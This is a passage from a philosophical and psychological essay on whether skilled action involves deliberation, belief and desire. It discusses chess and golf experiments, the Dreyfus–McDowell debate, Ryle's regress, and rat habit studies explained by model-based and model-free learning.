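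Burns's result doesn't show that players lose little by moving fast. If everyone in a tournament played blitz 300 rating points below her usual level, the better players would still beat the weaker ones and the correlation would be perfect, although everyone would be playing much worse. The result concerns the differences between players, while the Dreyfuses' claim is about how well an expert plays.

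Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst tested the latter more directly in 2003, using a chess program to find the blunders that the same 23 grandmasters made in hundreds of games at different speeds. The grandmasters made about five blunders per thousand moves at the slow, classical speed and about seven in rapid games, where their blunders were also larger. In 40-move games, that is about one blunder every five games compared with one every three and a half. Grandmasters still play very well at the faster speed, but even a rapid game gives them several times longer for each move than the Dreyfuses' five to ten seconds.

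Whether a drop in performance counts as serious depends partly on what one compares it with. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon studied exhibitions in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, faced several strong opponents at once and so had less time for each move. His rating in these games was 2646 instead of about 2750, a drop they called slight. Frenk van Harreveld and colleagues replied that a drop of this size would have moved him from first place to around sixtieth at the time. On the standard rating formula, a player 104 points below Kasparov's usual level could expect to score only about 35 per cent against him.

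Van Harreveld's team also compared games played under different time limits on an internet chess server and in world championship matches. As the limits became tighter, the difference between two players' ratings predicted the winner less well. If stronger players won mainly through fast recognition, tighter limits should have reduced their advantage relatively little. Burns had found that the effect of tighter limits was smaller among stronger players, so the evidence is mixed on whether the best players depend less on slow thought than others do. There is much clearer evidence that they play better with more time.

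Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, argues in *Chess and the conscious mind* (2018) that chess players deliberate consciously even when each has only one minute for the whole game. She relies on players' reports and two small studies of her own. Players in such games average little more than a second per move, though they can spend several seconds on one move by playing the next few immediately. Reports made after the game are weak evidence because players may be rationalizing their moves. But if Montero is even partly right, good play at high speed doesn't show that players aren't deliberating.

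### Whether more thought improves the choice

Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, studied what slow thinking adds to chess players' decisions. They gave players tactical problems and used a chess program to compare each player's initial preference with her final move. Experts and less skilled players both improved their choices by thinking for longer, on easy problems as well as hard ones. eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012) contrasted this result with Malcolm Gladwell's suggestion in *Blink* that people are sometimes better off relying on intuition.

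Hubert Dreyfus could reply that many strong tournament players are only competent or proficient on his scale, and that on his account such players should benefit from calculation. But this reply doesn't apply to the grandmasters Chabris and Hearst studied, who are experts by any standard.

A better reply is that tactical problems favour calculation, because a player can find the best move by working through the possibilities. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition* (2022) compared tactical positions with strategic ones, where the consequences of a move take longer to appear. Players chose a move quickly, named other possible moves and then made a considered choice. The less skilled players did worse in tactical positions than in strategic ones, especially under time pressure. Researchers later repeated the design with somewhat lower-rated players and found that the first move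 these players thought of was not clearly better than their later ideas. The value of a first idea therefore seems to depend on both the player's skill and the kind of position.

Intuitive judgement of a whole position clearly improves with skill. *Intuition in chess* reports a test of 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, who evaluated positions after seeing them briefly. The better players made smaller errors, and skill accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in error size. All the players found complex positions harder than simple ones. This is good evidence for the positive part of the Dreyfuses' account, that experts take in situations that others have to work out.

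Outside chess, *When should I trust my gut* (2012) reports two experiments with tasks that are hard to break into parts, one about basketball and one about telling genuine designer handbags from fakes. Intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew more about the subject. This also supports the Dreyfuses, but "analysis" here means judging in a certain way when instructed to, and people who are good at recognising a fake handbag may have had very little practice in analysing one, whereas grandmasters have practised calculating for thousands of hours.

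Montero and Cory Evans argued in one paper that even the intuitive side of chess is rational. *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, a reply to that paper, maintains that both their view and Dreyfus's are too extreme, and that chess expertise combines intuition with deliberative search, with perception contributing to both. This view fits the experiments best. A grandmaster who looks at a position intuitively sees a few promising moves, which makes her calculation more efficient. When she follows one of them in her imagination, she reaches further positions that she can again judge at a glance.

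### Attention to one's own movements

Chess is a poor example for the claim that thinking does harm, since a player can think for ten minutes and then move a piece in one second. A golfer's stroke or a driver's steering may be over before she could deliberate. The best-known experiments on movement are by the psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr, who in 2001 asked members of a university golf team and novices to putt. Afterwards both groups described how one putts in general and what they had done on one particular putt. The team members gave fuller general descriptions than the novices but remembered less about the mechanics of the particular putt.

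Beilock and Carr then gave people a putter with a bent, weighted shaft. With it, the experienced golfers remembered much more about individual putts. Dreyfus would expect this, and so would Heidegger, who thought a carpenter notices her hammer when something goes wrong with it. But these golfers also remembered more than the novices about higher-level matters, such as assessing the putt. They had apparently stopped attending to their arms but were still thinking about what they were doing.

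To learn whether attention to a movement harms performance, experimenters have to direct people's attention to it. In 2002 Beilock, Carr and two colleagues had about twenty experienced golfers putt under two conditions. In one the golfers listened for a particular sound, and in the other they monitored their stroke so they could say "stop" the moment they finished it. They were less accurate when they monitored the stroke. The team then asked footballers to dribble round cones while reporting which side of the foot had last touched the ball. Reporting slowed skilled players using their better foot, but it didn't have the same effect on novices, or on skilled players using their weaker foot. In a further study experienced golfers putted better when told to hurry than when told to take care, whereas novices putted worse.

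These results support the claim that attending to the details of a movement harms people who are good at it, but they don't show that deliberation does. A golfer who has to announce the end of her follow-through is reporting something she would never normally need to know, not weighing options or considering how the green slopes. Montero has long objected that such experiments ask experts to think about the wrong things.

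Psychologists also use attention to explain choking, in which someone performs well below her usual level under pressure. One theory is that anxious people start to monitor movements that would go better unmonitored. Beilock and Carr tested this by having beginners make several hundred putts and then offering them a reward for improving. Those who had practised normally, or while distracted, got worse under this pressure. Those who had practised in front of a video camera did not, perhaps because the camera had already got them used to watching themselves. However, people who have made only a few hundred putts are still not experts. A rival theory is that worry distracts people from what they need to attend to. This seems more likely for tasks such as mental arithmetic, in which people have to hold several things in mind.

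Coaches have drawn a broader lesson from such research, that people should attend to the effect of a movement, such as the path of the ball, and not to their bodies. In 2024 Brad McKay and colleagues reanalysed the data behind this advice, allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The estimated benefit to immediate performance fell to almost nothing (0.01 standard deviations). Most of these data do not come from experts, and the comparison differs from the one Beilock and Carr made, so Beilock and Carr's results may still stand. But the reanalysis is a good reason to be careful with small experiments on attention, and it casts doubt on a general rule against thinking about one's body.

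### Thinking that guides a skilled movement

Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain proposed an alternative called meshed control in 2016. On their theory, automatic processes and conscious thought both control skilled action. Thought mostly controls strategy, such as what the person is trying to do and how to respond as the situation changes, while automatic processes carry out most of the details. When conditions are difficult or unusual, thought controls more of the action, and a skilled person may deliberately adjust some feature of the movement itself.

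On this theory, the driver notices the rain and decides to take the next few bends gently. She doesn't have to decide how far to lift her foot at each one, because her decision has already changed how she responds to them. Her thinking therefore has a function that the Dreyfuses' description of the expert leaves out. The theory also explains why experts can be very attentive when things are going well, as when a driver concentrates fully on a fast, wet road without thinking about her ankle.

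Much of the evidence that Christensen and his colleagues cite comes from what skilled people say about their experience, so it has the same weakness as the Dreyfuses' descriptions. A driving experiment supports the theory with measurements of performance. In 2014 Nathan Medeiros-Ward, Joel Cooper and David Strayer asked people to keep to their lane in a simulator while doing a memory task. A harder memory task made them keep to their lane more steadily when the road was calm and predictable, but less steadily when there were gusts of wind.

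In calm conditions, the drivers did slightly better when they had less attention to spare for steering, as Beilock and Carr would expect. But when the car needed frequent correction, they evidently needed to think about steering. These were ordinary drivers, and the Dreyfuses could say that a real expert would have enough experience of wind to cope automatically. This might be true of gusts, but every driver sometimes meets a combination of weather, traffic and roadworks that is new to her, and Dreyfus agrees that she then has to deliberate. The experiment suggests that her need for thought increases gradually as conditions get less predictable, rather than beginning only when her coping has broken down.

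### Deliberation that Dreyfus allows

The Dreyfuses write in *From Socrates to Expert Systems* that the best experts, "when time permits, think before they act". They call this deliberative rationality and contrast it with the calculative rationality of people at earlier stages, who apply rules and theories. An expert who deliberates in this sense examines the plan and the action that already seem right to her. The order of events may have led her to see the situation one way when another was just as reasonable. She can guard against this by trying to see it differently or by asking other people how they see it.

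White argues that Dreyfus's framework also allows experts to practise deliberately, and that they could hardly acquire new skills or refine old ones otherwise. A tennis player who changes her grip will be clumsy and self-conscious for a few weeks, and will play worse during that time because she is thinking about her hand. Dreyfus can accept this loss for the sake of a better stroke later. So even if attention harms her play on a given day, it does not follow that she ought to avoid it.

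These allowances make the Dreyfuses' view much more plausible, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that an expert does not calculate. The grandmasters in de Groot's transcripts questioned their first impressions, but they also asked what would follow if they captured a certain piece and the opponent recaptured. This is the "if–then" reasoning that Heidegger found in the carpenter. The Dreyfuses say that experts use intuition, not calculation, even when they reflect, but for chess this is false unless they count following a line of moves as intuition.

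The claim that experts act without thinking is most convincing for familiar tasks that leave no time to compare options, such as easing off the accelerator on a bend or returning a serve. People can do these things well without deliberating, and often do them worse if they try to monitor their movements. But grandmasters deliberate constantly and play better for it, so deliberating is no sign that someone lacks expertise. There is also little evidence that thinking about what to do, as opposed to how one's limbs are moving, harms experts who have time for it.

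A golfer who putts without deliberating has usually still judged that the green slopes to the left, and she wants the ball to go in the hole. If she misjudges the slope, she will play a smooth, unreflective stroke in the wrong direction. Her belief and desire can therefore explain where she aims, even though they don't explain how she moves her wrists. A follower of Dreyfus may answer that she simply sees where the putt should go, and that we are wrong to call this a belief.

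## Whether skilled action is guided by concepts or knowledge

A golfer may see that her putt should start to the left without working it out, and still be able to tell her caddie why she aimed there. John McDowell holds that an action like this can be rational even though no reasoning came before it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defend intellectualism, the view that knowing how to putt is itself knowledge of a fact. Neither view requires skilled people to deliberate, but both keep a role for reason or belief that Dreyfus wanted to remove.

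### Having a reason without reasoning

In a passage Cheng quotes in *Agent and Person*, McDowell imagines someone following a marked trail who goes right at a fork because a signpost points that way. She doesn't stop to decide that the signpost gives her a reason. McDowell says that her ability to answer "There was a signpost pointing to the right" when asked why she went that way may be enough to show that she responded rationally. This ability distinguishes her from someone who went right at random, or who saw the signpost and didn't understand it.

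A dog that runs from danger responds to a reason, in a sense. But a person can step back from her urge to run and ask whether the danger is a good enough reason for running. McDowell calls this responding to reasons "as such", and he calls the capacities that belong to it "conceptual capacities". A person doesn't have to step back every time she acts, as long as she could. She also doesn't need a word for what she is doing. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell wrote that a kind person need not think of his behaviour as kind, or even have the concept of kindness.

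The walker's answer is weaker evidence than McDowell suggests, since people sometimes invent their reasons afterwards and believe them. A better test is whether other information would change her behaviour. If she hears that pranksters have turned the signpost round, she will ignore the sign, whereas a sheep that had learned to turn where the post points would keep turning. Our driver passes the same test if she keeps her speed after learning that the shine on the road is only paint. McDowell's claim is partly about how wide a range of considerations can affect what a person does, and we can check that without asking the person what they were thinking.

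### Anscombe's question "Why?"

McDowell's signpost example resembles an idea in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for the agent's reason, applies to it. A driver who is asked why she is slowing down can reject the question by saying that she didn't know she was, or that her leg jerked. Answering "No particular reason" doesn't reject it. Anscombe compared this to the question of how much money someone has in his pocket, which still applies if the answer is "None".

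Anscombe's best-known example is a man who moves his arm up and down, and in doing so works a pump, fills a house's water tank and poisons the people who live there. If we ask why he is moving his arm, he can say he is pumping, and if we ask why he is pumping, he can say he is filling the tank. Each answer describes something larger that he is already doing. Davidson took from Anscombe the idea that one action can have many descriptions, but he wanted the explanation to cite a belief and a desire that caused the action, whereas Anscombe thought the order of the descriptions explained it.

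Anscombe also held that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing it, and she called this practical knowledge. Someone who writes on a blackboard with her eyes shut knows what she is writing, although she may need to look to keep it legible. Davidson objected that a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may not know whether he is succeeding, but if he succeeds, he has made them intentionally. The objection seems right, so the knowledge requirement needs limiting, perhaps to knowing what one is trying to do.

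Dreyfus attacked the requirement on other grounds. Gehrman and Schwenkler report his point that people often find they have been waving their arms about, or have taken all the right turns on a familiar route, without knowing it. He liked to quote the basketball player Larry Bird, who said that he had often passed the ball and only realised it a moment later. If Bird learned of his pass in this way, it was not intentional by Anscombe's standard, though it may have been his best play of the game. Anscombe's defenders can say that Bird knew all along that he was playing basketball and trying to set up a shot. That is plausible, but this knowledge does not include the pass itself.

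### The exchange between Dreyfus and McDowell

Dreyfus began the debate in 2005 with an address called "Overcoming the Myth of the Mental". In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell had argued that all human perception involves concepts, because an experience without concepts could not give anyone a reason to believe anything. Philosophers call the opposite assumption the Myth of the Given. Dreyfus accused McDowell of falling for another myth, that the mind is at work in everything people do. He compared human intelligence to a building, with skilled coping, which people share with infants and animals, on the ground floor and conceptual thought on an upper storey. He also assumed that using concepts means applying general rules from a detached standpoint, which experts learn to stop doing.

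McDowell replied in "What Myth?" (2007) that he had never held this view of concepts. His model was Aristotle's *phronesis* (practical wisdom), a sensitivity to what a particular situation requires. Dreyfus also appealed to phronesis, as an example of expertise without reasons. Van Grunsven's *Two Forms of Deliberation* compares their readings of Aristotle and sides with McDowell.

McDowell also answered Dreyfus's argument from animals. A cat and a woman, he said, may both go through a hole in a wall because it is big enough. The same description fits both, but the woman's going through may still be an exercise of her rationality. McDowell is right that Dreyfus's conclusion doesn't follow, but this doesn't establish his own. If the woman and the cat move in the same way, the difference must lie in what could have stopped them, such as a notice saying that the garden is private, which would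 stop only the woman.

In *The return of the myth of the mental* (2007), Dreyfus apologised for misreading McDowell but insisted that fully absorbed skill has content that is neither conceptual nor rational. He granted that monitoring helps people learn or solve problems, but repeated that it makes experts perform worse.

McDowell's second reply uses the example of someone who catches a frisbee on the spur of the moment. She understands what she is doing as catching it, even though she doesn't think about how to move her hands. If anyone asks why she did it, she can say that she just felt like it, an answer that a dog catching a frisbee can't give. McDowell summed this up by saying that an "I do" accompanies everything a person does intentionally. He warned that if Dreyfus treats the body as acting in place of the person, Dreyfus will have two person-like things where there is only one.

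In *Response to McDowell* (2007), Dreyfus now accepted that concepts can be specific to a situation, as when a carpenter notices that a hammer is too heavy for this job, but he thought that people use them only when something goes wrong. He also said that he should have objected to McDowell's emphasis on the subject rather than accusing him of detachment. Dreyfus argued that someone who is completely absorbed has no sense of herself as acting, and he quoted Sartre, who wrote that when he runs after a streetcar "there is no I". A grandmaster had told Dreyfus that under extreme time pressure his arm sometimes made a move before he could take in the position.

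Dreyfus nevertheless accepted that an "I" plans and begins a walk or a meal. He denied only that people experience an "I" in the movements that contribute to the activity. This is a large concession, because McDowell never claimed that the frisbee catcher chooses each hand movement separately. They still disagree about whether her awareness of what she is doing continues through the catch or stops once she is absorbed in it.

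Dreyfus argued that McDowell makes a category mistake when he says that conceptual capacities are always "operative", because people exercise a capacity only on some occasions and a capacity can't pervade anything. Cheng (2015), in *Self, Action, and Passivity*, answers that Dreyfus's idea of rationality is too narrow. A capacity can affect someone who isn't choosing to use it. A driver who knows English can't see the word "STOP" as a meaningless shape, however absorbed she is. But this example doesn't show that every movement involves concepts, and Dreyfus was entitled to ask for an argument that did. People can shuffle to a comfortable distance from each other in a lift without drawing on anything like the ability to read.

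Dreyfus's position became harder to defend as he made it more extreme. In 2013 Joseph Schear published a collection on the debate, *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, with new chapters by both men. Zahavi (2012), in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority*, a chapter for that volume, reports that Dreyfus now compared Olympic swimmers at their best to sleepwalkers and spoke of unconscious coping. Zahavi asks how a phenomenology of coping could then describe what coping is like. Swimmers who experience nothing have nothing to describe, so Dreyfus would lose the evidence on which he had always relied. But if they do experience something, the experience is theirs, even if they don't think about themselves.

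Zahavi also thinks that Dreyfus and McDowell both assume that having a mind is connected with concepts, reasons and self-critical thought. They disagree only about whether absorbed action involves the mind. Zahavi rejects this connection because infants and many animals have experiences of their own without concepts. This is a good reason to doubt that we must choose between McDowell's rational agent and Dreyfus's mindless one.

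Others besides Bergamin have noticed how close Heidegger can look to McDowell. Rey (2012) offers a reading that brings the two together, and Dreyfus admitted in a note that Heidegger speaks of a self-awareness that accompanies all of Dasein's behaviour. Dreyfus preferred Merleau-Ponty on this point.

### Knoblauch's throws

Dreyfus's most heavily pressed case is Chuck Knoblauch, who won an award in 1997 as the best fielding second baseman in his baseball league. After he joined the New York Yankees, he began to miss the easy throw to first base, and one of his throws hit a spectator in the face. Dreyfus, as quoted by Cheng, says that Knoblauch could still field a hard-hit ball and throw it accurately when he had no time to think, but that when he had time, he attended to the mechanics of his throw and lost control of it. Dreyfus concluded that the mind is an enemy of skilled action.

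McDowell read the case differently. Throwing to first base had been a basic action for Knoblauch, something he did without doing anything else as a means to it. When he began to reflect on the mechanics, he tried to make the movements of his arm into separate actions, and he could no longer combine them into a throw. But even when he threw well, he had known what he was doing and why, because he could have said that he was throwing to first base to get the runner out. On this reading, he lost a skill, but the loss doesn't show that his reason had been absent while he had it.

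Dreyfus wrote that this account of Knoblauch's trouble had convinced him, but he still thought that milder monitoring, even noticing that things are going well, would interrupt an expert's flow and make her play worse.

McDowell's reading is better supported. The experiments in which golfers putt worse concern attention to one's movements, such as watching one's elbow, which is different from knowing that one is throwing to first base. Cheng adds that the walker at the signpost gives her reason afterwards, when doing so can't disturb her walking. Reflection also may not have caused Knoblauch's problem, since he may have started to watch his arm because his throws were already going wrong. His success with hurried throws fits Dreyfus's explanation, but he may instead have been more anxious about easy throws, which a professional is never supposed to miss.

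### Two senses of "conceptual"

Rouse distinguishes the concepts at work in a performance from the norms for assessing it. White takes this distinction from Rouse's chapter in Schear's collection, and it helps to explain why Dreyfus and McDowell made so little progress, since it shows that both of their claims could be true. Dreyfus's evidence is about the performance. If the carpenter is not aware of her hammer while she works, she is presumably not applying the concept of a hammer to it. McDowell's signpost example is mostly about assessment, because the walker can have a good or a bad reason for her turn, whatever happened in her head at the fork.

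McDowell adds to the confusion by calling conceptual capacities "operative", which suggests that they are doing something during the action. If he means only that we can ask the walker for her reason, Dreyfus need not disagree. If he means that her conceptual capacities helped produce the turn, his claim needs evidence of a kind that neither philosopher provides.

O'Connor, in *The Phenomenology of Everyday Expertise and the Emancipatory Interest*, objects that if absorbed action involves no reasons, nobody who acts in this way can be acting for the wrong reasons. An experienced interviewer, for example, might warm at once to candidates who went to his old school. He responds fluently and without deliberating, and the situation seems to draw the response out of him. We want to say that he favoured these candidates for a bad reason. Dreyfus can say that the interviewer is responsible because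 he could have stopped himself, but this doesn't explain what was wrong with his response.

Bergamin takes a middle position, likening everyday coping to the way animals get about but calling it "post-conceptual" because language and culture have shaped the world in which people cope. For example, a driver once had to learn what a slip road is, but now she simply drives along it. This view fits what both sides say about learning, but it leaves open whether the concept still affects her driving once she is an expert or only helped her become one.

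McDowell's reply preserves the practice of explaining actions by reasons, and with it most of the interpretive reading of the belief-desire model. We can still say that the walker believed the signpost and wanted to stay on the trail, as long as we don't suppose that she consulted these attitudes. The reply doesn't preserve the architectural reading, since it doesn't require separately stored beliefs and desires. McDowell also rejects Hume's claim that an independent desire must supply the motive. He thinks that a kind person's view of what a situation requires can explain that person's action, and that we may then credit the person with a desire simply because they acted on that view.

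### Knowing how and Ryle's regress

Intellectualists give belief a more specific role in skilled action. Their main opponent is Gilbert Ryle, who distinguished knowing how from knowing that in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). A person can know many facts about chess and still play badly. Ryle rejected the view that acting intelligently means considering a truth about how to act and then putting it into practice. He argued that this view leads to an infinite regress.

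1. Suppose that anyone who does something intelligently must first consider a proposition about how to do it.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something a person can do intelligently or stupidly. A chess player may think of a maxim that has nothing to do with her position.
3. So, to consider the first proposition intelligently, she must first consider another one, about how to consider the first.
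4. The same is true of the second proposition, and so on without end.
5. Nobody could then begin to act intelligently. Since people do act intelligently, the supposition is false.

In "Knowing How" (2001), Stanley and Williamson say the regress argument needs two premises. The first is that whoever does something uses knowledge of how to do it. This is true only of intentional actions, since people digest food without knowing how. The second is that whoever uses knowledge of a fact contemplates the fact. But someone who turns a doorknob uses her knowledge that this opens the door without deliberately contemplating it. If we say she contemplates it automatically, then her contemplating isn't an intentional action and requires no further know-how, so the regress stops at the first step.

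This is a good answer to the regress as Ryle stated it, and it shows that knowledge can guide people who don't stop to think. But it may not solve the problem behind the regress. A driver who knows that one should slow down on wet bends must still recognise that this bend is wet and that she should slow down now. If she needs to know another fact to do this, we can ask how she applies that one. An intellectualist can say that she applies it automatically. Ryle could accept this and add that applying what one knows at the right moment is a large part of what we mean by skill.

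Stanley and Williamson's theory starts from grammar. Someone who knows where to buy a newspaper knows, of some place, that she can buy one there. Similarly, they say, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. They see that this isn't enough, because Hannah, who has never ridden, might watch John cycle past and learn that she could ride in that way too, but still not know how. They therefore add that she must grasp the fact under a "practical mode of presentation". They compare this to the difference between seeing in a mirror that a man's trousers are on fire and realising that the man is you.

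The comparison shows that people can know one fact in different ways, but it doesn't explain what Hannah lacks. If grasping the way practically is just being able to ride, then the theory reintroduces Ryle's ability under another name. Stanley and Williamson can't quite equate the two, because they think that a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play. But they also say that thinking of a way practically involves complex dispositions, and these seem to provide most of the explanation.

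The same difficulty arises with the flight instructors, none of whom could state the order in which they scanned their dials. Intellectualists can say that each instructor knew that *this* was a way to scan the dials, where "this" picks out what he did. But if he could use this knowledge only by scanning, crediting him with it adds little to saying that he could scan. Ryleans can describe the case more naturally. Löwenstein, in *Know-how as Competence*, takes know-how to be a complex ability to do something well, guided by an understanding of what doing it well requires. This gives understanding a role without equating the skill with knowledge of a fact.

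### Motor acuity

The case of the amnesic patient Henry Molaison (H.M.) seemed to show that skill doesn't require knowledge of facts. Surgeons had removed parts of his brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, and he could no longer form lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer errors each day, although he always believed he had never done the task before.

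Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer replied in 2013 that someone had to tell H.M. what to do at the start of each session, and that he used this knowledge in tracing the star. In their view, practice had improved his *motor acuity*, the precision with which he carried out a movement he had chosen. They concluded that a skill consists of knowledge of what to do and motor acuity, which isn't knowledge of facts. They also accepted that knowledge of what to do ultimately rests on basic actions, such as grasping an object, which are not skills.

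This is a sensible account of H.M., but accepting it means conceding a good deal to Dreyfus. A club player and a professional may both know that they should hit the ball down the line, but differ mainly in how well they can do it. On Stanley and Krakauer's view, much of this difference lies outside what either player knows. Ellen Fridland objected in 2014 that Stanley's approach makes fine control look like a mindless mechanism, when it is intelligent. A professional who decides to disguise her shot changes how she turns her wrist, so her control responds to her purpose in a way that mere precision would not.

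Stanley and Williamson returned to the subject in a 2017 paper, "Skill", where they treat a skill as a disposition to gain the knowledge that guides particular actions. This fits a player who keeps learning where her opponent is and what shot is open to her. It also makes their theory depend less on facts stored in advance, which brings it closer to Dreyfus's view that an expert responds to each situation as it comes. They still differ from Dreyfus in holding that what the player gains as she looks at the court is knowledge, and can be true.

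If intellectualists are right, skilled action involves a belief, as the causal reading requires. On the usual view, anyone who knows something also believes it, so the driver believes that easing off in this way will keep her on the road. This belief and her desire to stay on the road together form a reason of Davidson's kind, which can cause her to act without her thinking about it. Intellectualists do not expect beliefs to explain the details of how her foot moves. They also say nothing about desire. Someone who knows both how to spin a car and how to avoid spinning it will do whichever she wants, unless practice has made her foot move regardless of what she wants.

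## How experiments separate goal-directed action from habit

When a practised driver eases off the accelerator, her foot may move out of habit, regardless of what she wants, or because she wants to stay on the road. Watching her on ordinary roads won't show which, because the movement is the same either way. Psychologists who study animals have the same problem, and they can't ask a rat for its reasons. In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to tell from behaviour alone whether a belief and a desire explain what an animal does.

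### A test for belief and desire

Suppose a hungry rat presses a lever and food drops into a tray. On the belief-desire model, the rat presses because it wants the food and believes that pressing brings it. Heyes and Dickinson argued that if this is right, the rat should press less when it no longer wants the food, and when pressing no longer brings the food. They counted an action as goal-directed only if it meets both conditions. The rival explanation is habit, which in this research means a direct link between a stimulus and a response. On this explanation, past rewards have made the sight of the lever trigger a press, and the rat doesn't press to get anything.

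Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the test. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger built a runway in which a food bowl moved in the same direction as a chick at twice its speed. If the chick ran towards the bowl, the bowl moved further away, and if the chick walked away, the bowl caught up with it. The chicks mostly kept running after the bowl. Rats did better in a 1980 experiment by Lynn Hammond, who trained thirsty rats to press a lever for water and then gave them water just as often when they didn't press. They pressed much less, even though water was as likely as before to follow a press.

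The chicks' failure is weaker evidence than the rats' success. A chick might believe that it can reach food by running towards it, which is nearly always true outside Hershberger's runway, and be slow to give up that belief. People also keep beliefs long after the evidence counts against them.

### Rats that no longer want the food

In 1981 Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested whether rats press a lever less when the food they earn by pressing it loses its value. Hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind whatever they did. The experimenters then gave each rat an aversion to either the earned food or the free food by making the rat ill after it ate that food. When the rats could press the lever again, but no food came, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than those with an aversion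 to the free food.

Since both groups had been ill, illness alone doesn't explain the difference. Withholding the food during the final test also mattered, because otherwise the rats could have learned to stop pressing from each disgusting mouthful. Without the food, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is disgusting. A link between the lever and pressing contains no information about the food, so it could not have made one group press less than the other.

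Rats apparently have to learn by eating how good a food is when they are hungry or full. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then tested them when they were less hungry. The change in hunger made no detectable difference to their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. Bernard Balleine had found in 1992 that rats trained to press while full didn't press more when they became hungry, unless they had eaten the food they were pressing for while hungry. This need to learn a food's value suggests that a rat desires a particular outcome, as the belief-desire model requires, rather than having a general drive that makes it more active.

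Long training can remove the effect of devaluing the food. In 1982 Christopher Adams let some rats make 100 rewarded presses and others 500, then gave them an aversion to the food. Both groups learned to reject the food, but only the rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed less. By Heyes and Dickinson's test, a desire for the food helped to explain the pressing after 100 rewards but not after 500, although the pressing would have looked the same to a casual observer.

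Studies of brain damage support the idea that goal-directed action and habit depend on separate processes. In 2003 Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau found that rats with damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex pressed out of habit even after short training. The next year Henry Yin and colleagues reported that rats with damage to the outer part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, still responded to devaluation after training that would make other rats habitual. These results would be hard to explain if "goal-directed" and "habitual" were just two ways to describe a single process.

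A rat that passes the test need not have a thought structured like a sentence. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, discuss simpler mechanisms in which thinking of a goal brings to mind the action that used to achieve it, or thinking of an action brings to mind its usual outcome. They hold that such associations can capture the belief-desire psychology of human decisions. But an association between pressing and food does not represent pressing as the *cause* of the food, so a rat with nothing more would have a rather thin belief. Shea (2008) treats sensitivity to devaluation as the signature of goal-directed choice and separately asks how far such choices in people use concepts.

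### Two ways to value an action

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained the difference between the two kinds of pressing with ideas from reinforcement learning, the study of how a machine or animal can learn from rewards by trial and error. A *model-based* agent stores what its actions lead to and how good each outcome is, and works out the value of an action from these. A *model-free* agent stores only a running estimate of how well an action has paid, called Q, which it corrects after each attempt:

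Q ← Q + α(r + γ max Q′ − Q)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and max Q′ is the highest stored value among the actions available next. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The expression in brackets is the difference between how well things turned out and how well the agent expected them to.

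Suppose a press produces food with probability 0.8 and the food is worth 1. By the end of training, both agents value pressing at about 0.8. Then the food becomes worthless. The model-based agent multiplies 0.8 by the food's new value of 0, so it values pressing at 0. The model-free agent doesn't store a separate value for the food, so its estimate stays at about 0.8 until it presses and gets less reward than it predicted. If no reward follows and there is nothing further to gain, each press reduces its estimate by 10% at a learning rate of α = 0.1.

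| Stage | Model-based value | Model-free value |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Food worthless, no press yet | 0.8 × 0 = 0 | 0.8 |
| After 1 unrewarded press | 0 | 0.72 |
| After 10 unrewarded presses | 0 | 0.28 |
| After 20 unrewarded presses | 0 | 0.10 |

A model-free agent that still liked the food would go through exactly the same sequence of values in the test as one that no longer did, since neither would get anything for pressing. Experimenters therefore compare two groups instead of just checking whether the rats slow down.

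The model-based calculation is the expected utility formula applied to a single outcome. The probability plays the role of belief, and the value plays the role of desire. Because the agent stores the two separately, the agent fits even the architectural reading of the belief-desire model. The model-free estimate can't be divided this way, so there is no answer to how much of the agent's pressing comes from belief and how much from desire. An agent would also arrive at 0.8 if every press brought food worth 0.8, and the two histories can't be told apart from the estimate alone.

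Daw and his colleagues suggested that the brain relies on whichever estimate of an action's value is less uncertain. When an animal has had little experience, calculating from outcomes makes better use of it. After long training in a stable setting, the stored estimate is reliable, while a calculation with several steps may still introduce errors. This explains why rats form habits with practice, and helps explain why rats that work for two foods with two different actions often remain goal-directed for much longer. A skilled driver or tennis player deals with many actions and outcomes, so we shouldn't assume that her training resembles that of a rat with one lever.

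### The difficulty of producing habits in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi, Balleine and John O'Doherty reported that people can form habits in the way rats do. Participants pressed buttons for chocolates and corn chips, some for one day and some for three. Then they ate one of the two foods until they were tired of it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that food afterwards, but those with three days did not.

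Other researchers have struggled to repeat this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments in which longer training didn't make people more habitual. Two used versions of a task in which people pressed to avoid something unpleasant, one tested whether people could stop responding for rewards that had become worthless, and two repeated the 2009 experiment. A 2022 study by Eva Pool and colleagues, planned jointly by four laboratories, also found no overall effect of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that training did make less stressed people more habitual, while more stressed people responded habitually from the start, but this needs a separate test.

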